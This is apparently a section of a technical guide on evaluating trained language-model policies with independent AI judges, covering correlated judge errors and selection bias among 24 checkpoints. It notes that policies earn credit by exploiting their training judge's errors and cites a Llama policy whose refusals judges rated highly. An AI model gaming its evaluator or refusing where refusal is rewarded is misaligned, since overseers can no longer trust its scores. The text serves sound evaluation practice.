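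### Using a different evaluator from the one in training

The model that evaluates a finished policy should not be the judge or student that trained it, because the policy would get credit for exploiting that model's errors. The evaluator should also not be the model that the student learned from, since the gold judge in Liu and colleagues' experiments rated the Llama policy's refusals highly.

Using a different model does not guarantee a reliable evaluation, since GPT-4.1 also gave that policy high marks. An evaluator from another developer may share fewer mistakes, but the experiments on correlated errors show that it will probably still share some. Kenton and colleagues suggest holding back a more powerful judge as a stand-in for the truth on tasks with no answer key. The proposal is reasonable, but they have not tested it. Before relying on such a judge, a developer should have people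 check a sample of its verdicts on outputs from a trained policy.

An evaluator also loses some of its independence each time a developer uses it to make a choice. Suppose a developer has 24 saved versions of a policy and picks the one with the highest average score. If the versions are equally good and the errors in their averages are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of one point, the chosen version will look about 1.9 points better than it is. The developer should therefore score it again with an evaluator that was not used to choose it.
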